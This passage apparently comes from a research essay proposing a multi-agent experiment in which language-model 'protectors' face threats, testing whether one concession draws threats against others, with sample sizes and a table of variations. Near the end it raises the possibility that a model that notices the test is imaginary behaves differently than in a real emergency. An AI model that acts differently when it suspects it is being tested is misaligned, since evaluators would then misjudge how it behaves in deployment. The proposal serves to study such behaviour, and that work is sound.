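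No published experiment appears to measure whether a language model's concession to a threat leads to more threats against others. Researchers could do so with four protectors and one adaptive threatener that changes its behavior as it learns. The payoffs could be those of the earlier 13*q* − 4 model. Each game would go as follows:

1. The protectors discuss their policies and each chooses one.
2. The software picks a protector at random and sends it a threat in the threatener's name.
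3. The software also decides at random whether that protector concedes or refuses. The other four agents see this as the protector's own choice.
4. From then on, the threatener can threaten as many protectors as it likes, and the protectors answer for themselves.

The main measure would be whether the threatener threatens any of the other three protectors in the next round. Because the first answer is random, any consistent difference between games with a concession and games with a refusal must come from that answer. Researchers cannot rule out other causes this way using kidnapping records.

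Suppose the threatener goes after another protector in 20% of games after a refusal and 30% after a concession. Researchers would need about 290 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could then vary the setting:

| What varies | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| What the threatener sees | The number of concessions; a clue that is right 80% of the time; every protector's policy |
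| The protectors' instructions | Protect their own wards; protect everyone equally |
| The agreement | None; a pledge without penalties; a refusal fund; readable REFUSE(2) programs |
| The protectors' models | Four copies; four different models |
| The threatener | A simple learning program; a language model |

Testing all 96 combinations would take almost 56,000 games. That is feasible, since Smith and colleagues analyzed more than 52,000 conversations, though games with five agents would take more computation.

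Under the 13*q* − 4 model, a forced concession should endanger the refusers if policies are hidden, but not if they are visible. If the threatener were a learning program, it would follow profits by design, so the experiment would mainly test the protectors. With a language model as the threatener, the experiment would also test whether this spillover occurs at all. The researchers would need a language model that will make threats, or they might mistake its reluctance for successful deterrence.

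The same games could test Armstrong's worry that threateners will make examples of refusers. After half of the forced refusals, the software would carry out the threat, and the researchers would count how often the other three protectors later conceded. The researchers could also ask the protectors, in separate questions, how a concession would affect other wards. The answers would distinguish protectors that conceded without foreseeing the harm from those that foresaw it.

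The patients would be imaginary, and a model that noticed this might refuse threats more firmly than it would in a real emergency. To make the test less obvious, the researchers could mix the threats with routine work and honest offers to trade. They would then also learn how often a protector mistakes an honest offer for extortion.
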